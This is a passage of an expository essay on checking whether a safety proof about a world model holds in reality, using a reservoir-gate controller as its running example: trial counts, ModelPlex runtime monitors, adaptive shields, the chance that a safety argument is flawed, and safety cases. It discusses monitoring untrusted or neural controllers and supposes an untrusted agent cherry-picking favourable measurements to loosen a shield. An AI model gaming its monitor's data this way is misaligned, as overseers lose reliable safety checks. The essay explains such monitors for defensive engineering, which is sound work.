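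Finding an error does not always lead to a correct model. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, for example, the language model failed to infer the missing tiebreak even from examples of it. But *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) reports that, for some simple systems with continuous motion, one of three families of language models worked out a missing rule from a handful of examples.

### Three thousand releases without a break

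A single move can refute a rule in a deterministic game, but engineers need many releases to estimate how often a levee breaks. A single release can't refute a break probability of 0.0001, because a levee with that probability does occasionally break.

Releasing is better than holding only if the chance of a break is below 1/1,001. If the chance were exactly that, the probability of *N* releases in a row without a break would be (1 - 1/1,001)<sup>*N*</sup>. To support a lower figure with 95% confidence, the engineers need enough releases to make this probability at most 5%:

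$$N \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1/1001)} \approx 2{,}998$$

So they need about 3,000 releases without a failure, which agrees with the 3/*N* rule. The 95% means that a levee at the break-even point would pass the test only one time in 20. It is not the probability that this levee is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

Passing the test shows only that releasing is probably no worse than holding. To support the model's own figure of 0.0001 with the same confidence, the engineers would need about 30,000 releases without a break. Even if the chance of a break really is 0.0001, the levee will break at least once in 2,998 releases, and so fail the shorter test, about 26% of the time. Engineers who plan from the start to tolerate one break need about 4,750 releases to show with the same confidence that releasing is no worse than holding.

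The calculation assumes that the chance of a break stays the same throughout. If the gate opens on 20 rainy nights a year, 3,000 releases take 150 years, and the levee is unlikely to be in the same condition at the end. Combining the records of 100 reservoirs shortens the test to 18 months, but the test then measures the average risk across their levees. Suppose one of the 100 is weak and breaks once in a hundred releases, while the others never break. The group will pass about three times out of four, although the weak levee's risk is ten times the break-even figure.

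The test can also cause the disaster it is meant to rule out. A levee that breaks once in 500 releases has only a 0.25% chance of passing, so the test is very likely to expose the weakness by flooding the town. Engineers can instead use old records or simulations if they have reason to think these resemble the real levee tonight.

### Monitors derived from the model

Another approach is to keep checking the model while the system runs, to detect changes in the environment. When Pan and colleagues changed what a click does in one game, the rules their agent had already learned rejected all 4,031 of the new transitions tested.

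*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a check from a model of a physical system and prove that the check is correct. Its main example is a water tank whose level *x* must stay between 0 and a maximum *m*. The controller measures the level at least once every ε seconds and then chooses a flow *f*, positive when the tank is filling and negative when it is draining. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate *f*. The controller may drain at most one litre per second and fill no faster than (*m* - *x*)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. A proof made in advance shows that the level stays within its limits in every run of the model.

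That proof does not cover a real tank with a faulty valve. The monitor has to detect when the real tank stops behaving like the model, and Mitsch and Platzer derive it as follows:

1. They write down the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one".
2. A theorem prover simplifies this statement. It replaces the endlessly repeated control loop with a single pass, solves the equation for the water level, and substitutes the measured values for unknowns such as the flow.
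3. The prover discards any conditions that it can prove in advance. The remaining ones depend on the measurements, and they become the monitor.

If *x* is the previous level, *x*<sup>+</sup> the current one, *f*<sup>+</sup> the chosen flow and *t*<sup>+</sup> the time between the measurements, the monitor for the tank checks that

$$-1 \leq f^+ \leq \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \quad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \quad x \geq 0, \quad x^+ \geq 0, \quad 0 \leq t^+ \leq \varepsilon.$$

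Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and the controller measures the level every four seconds. The controller is allowed to add at most 0.5 litres per second, and it chooses 0.25. The next reading should be 99 litres. If it is 99.6, more water is coming in than the model allows, perhaps because a valve has stuck, and the monitor switches to a safe fallback before the tank overflows. A monitor that only checked whether the level was above 100 would react too late. Real gauges are never exact, so practical monitors allow for a stated amount of measurement error and disturbance.

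Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check, the current level is safe. Each pair that passes is a possible step in the model, so the whole history is a possible run of the model, and the earlier proof covers all such runs. The theorem prover also proves that the simplified conditions imply the original statement, so there is no need to trust that a programmer listed every condition.

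A second kind of monitor checks each command before the valves carry it out and replaces an unsafe one with a default. This resembles the suggester-verifier design and also works with a controller that nobody understands. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex to monitor a neural network that drives a car, treating the network as a black box. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines a safety proof with monitoring for a controller in Autoware, a self-driving software system.

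### When the first warning comes too late

A monitor that checks measurements can only detect a deviation from the model after it has begun. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks whether a command will keep the system safe until the next measurement even if the real system deviates by up to some limit. Somebody has to supply that limit, because no guarantee is possible if the deviation could be arbitrarily large.

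*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves when a fallback can restore safety. If the controller chooses a bad command, the monitor can replace it before it has any physical effect. If the physical system departs from the model, the theorem requires the fallback to act at the start of the deviation. A program can often stop and report an error, but in a physical system "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else".

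The water tank is a favourable case, because the level rises gradually and closing a valve stops it. At the reservoir, the first visible deviation may be a broken levee, which closing the gate will not repair. The monitor may not even count the break as a deviation, because a ModelPlex monitor checks whether the model allows what happened, and the controller's model allows the levee to break with a probability of 0.0001. To show that this probability is wrong, engineers would have to count breaks over many releases, which brings back the problem of the 3,000 trials.

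They could instead monitor an earlier sign of a break, such as water seeping through the levee, and close the gate when seepage passes a threshold. This works only if seepage always starts early enough before a break, and if closing the gate then prevents the break. Both are new premises about levees, but they may be easier to test than the original probability, because seepage is common and does not itself cause a flood. However, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the formal model alone may not determine such thresholds, and a threshold chosen from test data is only as reliable as those data.

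The monitor also needs working sensors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared fault in sensing or timing can undermine both the permission to act and the fallback. If driftwood jams the river gauge at a low reading, a monitor that uses the same gauge may approve the release too. It could detect the fault when the reading fails to rise after the gate opens, but the released water would already be heading for the levee.

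### Monitors that learn their limits

A monitor with fixed limits has to allow for the worst conditions it might meet, so it often blocks actions that would be safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes limits that change as the system gathers measurements. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point, but nobody knows exactly how strongly it responds to its controls. The shield, a monitor with a fallback, lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time with the weakest braking consistent with the current bounds. As measurements narrow the bounds, the train can go faster.

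The measurements are noisy, so the shield averages them. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an average of *n* independent measurements will, with probability at least 1 - ε, be too low by no more than

$$\frac{z\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where ε is now the accepted risk of error and *z* depends on it. For a risk of one in a million, *z* is about 4.75. One measurement therefore requires a safety allowance of 4.75σ, while 100 measurements reduce it to 0.475σ.

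Every such estimate carries some risk, and the risks add up. The shield therefore sets a limit on total risk, counts the risk of each new estimate toward it, and stops updating its bounds when the limit is reached. The untrusted agent may suggest how to weight the measurements, but it can't see their values. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep only the most favourable.

Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe throughout its run with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. The theorem applies only in a "compatible" environment, meaning that once the true values of the unknown quantities are filled in, the model allows every change that can happen and the sensor noise follows the stated distribution. Although the shield can learn the values of those quantities, it can't detect that the model has the wrong form.

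A reservoir controller could use this method to learn how much the river rises for a given release, because every release provides another measurement. It could not safely learn how often the levee breaks, because the informative measurements would come from floods. If its model had no term for waves, the shield would not add one, no matter how much data the controller collected.

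## Weighing the chance that the model is wrong

Testing cannot show the reservoir's builders that they have thought of everything, but when it next rains, someone still has to decide whether the gate may open. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to include the chance of a mistake in such a decision.

They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that look watertight, many will have hidden flaws. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

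$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A),$$

where ¬*A* means that the argument is unsound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation would be a mistake in the report.

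### What doubt costs at the reservoir

For the controller, *X* is a broken levee and *A* means that the world model is right about tonight's release. The proof takes the probability of a break to be 0.0001. Suppose the builders think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the levee would then break in one release out of ten. The overall probability of a break is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001099.

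Releasing therefore has an expected utility of 1 - 1,001 × 0.001099, or about -0.10, so the gate should stay shut, even though the proof is valid and the builders are 99% sure of the model behind it.

Releasing is worth 0.8999 if the model is right and -99.1 if it is wrong. These values are 100 apart, so each percentage point of probability that the model is wrong lowers the expected value of releasing by 1. If that probability is 0.5%, releasing has an expected value of about +0.40. At about 0.9%, releasing and holding are equally good.

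A stronger proof does little to make up for this doubt:

| Proved chance of a break | Doubt about the model | Overall chance of a break | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.001099 | -0.10 |
| 0.0000001 | 1% | 0.0010001 | -0.001 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.001 | -0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.0005995 | +0.40 |

If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the gate should stay shut even if the levee can't break in the model. Halving that chance gains 0.5, while making the proved probability of a break a thousand times smaller gains only 0.1.

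The answer also depends heavily on how likely the levee is to break if the model is wrong. If it would then break only once in a hundred releases, releasing would be worth about +0.80 at 1% doubt. If it would certainly break, the builders could tolerate only 0.09% doubt. This equals the model error of 0.0009 that the transfer bound allows, because that bound is also calculated as if all the misplaced probability fell on the worst outcome.

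A weaker theorem can therefore justify more than a stronger one. Suppose the builders prove their bound for every break probability up to 0.0005, and put only a 0.2% chance on the true probability lying outside that range. Releasing is then worth at least +0.30. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe the same choice for AI companies in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A company can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, or it can make a more modest claim about the probability of a given amount of harm and have more confidence in it.

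### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. To find the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. They then build a model of this asteroid, which includes its position and speed and perhaps the pull of other planets. Finally, they calculate the probability. The theory (*T*) and the model (*M*) need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, while the calculation (*C*) has to be correct. If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

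$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

Calculations, models and theories have each failed in practice. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using physics that did not yet include radioactivity.

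Figures on how often this happens are patchy. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. For whole arguments, they use an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They treat this as a lower limit because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, though they add that error rates may differ between sciences. The controller's break-even doubt of 0.9% is near the top of that range, so a levee model that is only about as reliable as a published paper may not be reliable enough.

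A machine-checked proof mainly removes calculation errors. Suppose the builders put the chance of an inadequate theory at 0.1%, an inadequate model at 1% and a mistake in the calculation at 1%. Their total doubt is about 2.1%. A perfect checker would reduce it to 1.1%, which is still too high for the gate to open. The checker also covers only the calculations inside the proof, so it would miss a mistake in the spreadsheet where an engineer got the figure of 0.0001.

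### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to fears that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collision would create a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. An analysis for the RHIC accelerator at Brookhaven put this risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion bound.

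The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the planets and stars we can see. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

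The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, cited probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at a conference. Ord and colleagues instead started from the risk that people might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume so low a figure without further argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, which did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

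A flawed argument often has a true conclusion, as the correction to the RHIC analysis suggests, so the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed may be tiny. But that probability is very hard to estimate for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The reservoir's builders can estimate it more easily, because levees do break and engineers can look up how often levees wrongly judged to be sound have failed.

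### Does doubt always favour the fallback?

When the estimated risk is very low, a mistake in the model could leave the true risk far above the estimate but only slightly below it. The controller's estimate is 0.0001, so the true risk could be up to 0.9999 higher but at most 0.0001 lower.

Another objection is that some doubt always remains, so this reasoning might rule out every action. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can make the doubt much smaller. In the LHC analysis, the arguments were that black holes would decay, that any that did not decay could not lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. There is a danger only if all three arguments fail.

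The reservoir's builders could similarly support the figure of 0.0001 with a physical analysis of the levee and historical records. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, and releasing is worth about +0.89. But both arguments could fail for the same reason, such as leaving out waves. If half of the flaws in one also affect the other, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.5%, and releasing is worth +0.40.

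Ord and colleagues also consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the risks cancel out. The calculation above assumes that the fallback, holding the water, is certain to be worth 0, but if the model is wrong, the water behind the gate may be more dangerous than anyone thinks. Suppose holding would then have a 10% chance of flooding the town, the same as releasing. At 1% doubt, holding is worth -1.00 and releasing -0.10, so releasing is the better choice, as it is whenever holding has more than about a 1% chance of causing a flood if the model is wrong. Doubt therefore favours holding only when the builders have reasons to think it safe that do not come from the doubtful model.

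### Where the 1% comes from

The builders' 1% is a guess, based on an informal model of how often people like them make mistakes. That model could also be wrong, and so could any estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since this would take a further argument at a higher level. The builders could add "the model is wrong" to their prior as a hypothesis and have the proposer prove its theorem again, but the enlarged model might also be wrong.

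Ord and colleagues consider the chance that their own method is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The 10% chance that the method is right still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The builders can still do the arithmetic despite this regress. If they can't decide whether their doubt should be 0.5% or 2%, and consider both equally likely, they can use the average, 1.25%, which makes releasing worth -0.35. Further doubts about these figures only change the average. But the final figure is still an unproven judgement.

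*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that people have to work with rough expert estimates when doing nothing is itself one of the options. That justifies using a rough figure, but not relying on small differences in it. The controller's decision changes between a doubt of 0.8% and 1%, and nobody can estimate the doubt that precisely. It is more sensible to work backwards from the 0.9% threshold, as with the LHC, and ask whether there is a good case that the doubt is well below it.

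### Small worlds and large worlds

The formula also requires a probability of disaster if the model is wrong, and the builders can't list every way it could be wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage recognised this difficulty in the book where he set out the best-known axioms for expected utility theory with personal probabilities.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two possible states of the egg and three acts give six outcomes to compare. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, there are four states instead of two. The cook can handle any doubt they can name by adding states in this way.

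Taken to its limit, this would mean choosing a plan for one's whole life that covers every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan in full. People therefore consider only a "small world" with few enough possibilities to think through, but he could give no general rule for choosing one.

A small world can satisfy Savage's axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely, and would value a convertible at 3 if the summer is sunny and 1 if it is wet. With the car as the prize, a bet on sun is worth three times as much to this person as a bet on rain. An analyst who assumes the car's value is fixed will conclude that the person's probability for sun is 75%. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he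 had no practical test to rule it out, which he called "ground for caution". The controller's builders take a similar risk when they give every successful release the same utility of +1.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds and that many economists have forgotten this. In Binmore's account, a careful person imagines every possible course of events, asks what they would believe after each one, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The person gets their prior from this process rather than starting with one. In a large world, nobody can finish the process, and something nobody considered may happen. It can then be reasonable to rethink everything instead of just updating the old probabilities.

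Binmore also proposes that when we discover new possibilities, we keep the old probabilities and give a new event only the bounds they imply. For example, if an urn contains ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in unknown proportions, the probability of drawing a white ball is between 0 and 2/3. The rule works badly for the levee. When the builders first learn about waves, "a wave breaks the levee" is a new event inside the old one, "the levee breaks", which had a probability of 0.0001. Taken literally, the rule puts the new event's probability between 0 and 0.0001, although some schedules create waves that break the levee one time in a hundred. The rule allows for distinctions missing from the old model, but the discovery of waves should also make the builders distrust the old figure.

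Barrett and colleagues run into the same problem with new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Developers can't assess the risk of an attack that nobody has imagined, so they may plan to watch for new attacks after release. But the monitoring may also fail, and the risk of that is just as hard to assess. One suggestion is to rely more on resilience. If the town had an evacuation plan that reduced the harm of a flood from 1,000 to 100, releasing would be worth about +0.89 even at 1% doubt. The plan would help no matter what broke the levee, even if nobody had thought of the cause.

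### A proof inside a safety case

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants write a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe. A formal proof is usually one piece of that evidence. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes diagrams that show what a verification tool has proved and under which assumptions, because human auditors have to understand and accept the evidence.

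In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. At the reservoir, the first claim is that the checker accepted a proof of 0.8999 ≥ 0, which is almost certain. The claim the engineers need is that opening the real gate tonight is better than holding it shut. To infer the second claim from the first, they need a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the inference is sound, such as the model being accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that much of the remaining doubt often lies in these conditions.

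Experts record their confidence in each assumption as a personal probability that it is true. They do this only after reviewers have checked the logic and searched for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. If several premises must all be true, the total doubt is at most the sum of the separate doubts. To guarantee a total doubt below 0.9% across the reservoir theorem's five premises, the engineers need about 99.8% confidence in each, if the doubts are equal. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that 95% overall confidence in a small part of an AI safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components.

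Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding up doubts in this way but no longer do so in general. In a long argument, the sum soon becomes too large to be informative, and it doesn't reflect the added confidence from independent arguments that support the same claim. They also warn against relying too much on numbers. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on risk estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns.

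Engineers sometimes try to allow for the remaining doubt by claiming less than they believe. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines a typical example, in which someone is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses and therefore treats a failure rate below one in 1,000 as certain. If nothing is known about the other 1%, the system might fail on every use in that case, so the overall probability of failure could be about 1%, ten times the claimed limit. Justifying the one-in-1,000 limit takes slightly more than 99.9% confidence in the one-in-100,000 limit, unless a long record of safe operation has reduced the doubt.

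Bishop and colleagues saw this kind of reasoning in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure. Nobody had stated how confident they needed to be. After the reactor was licensed, extensive tests supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence.
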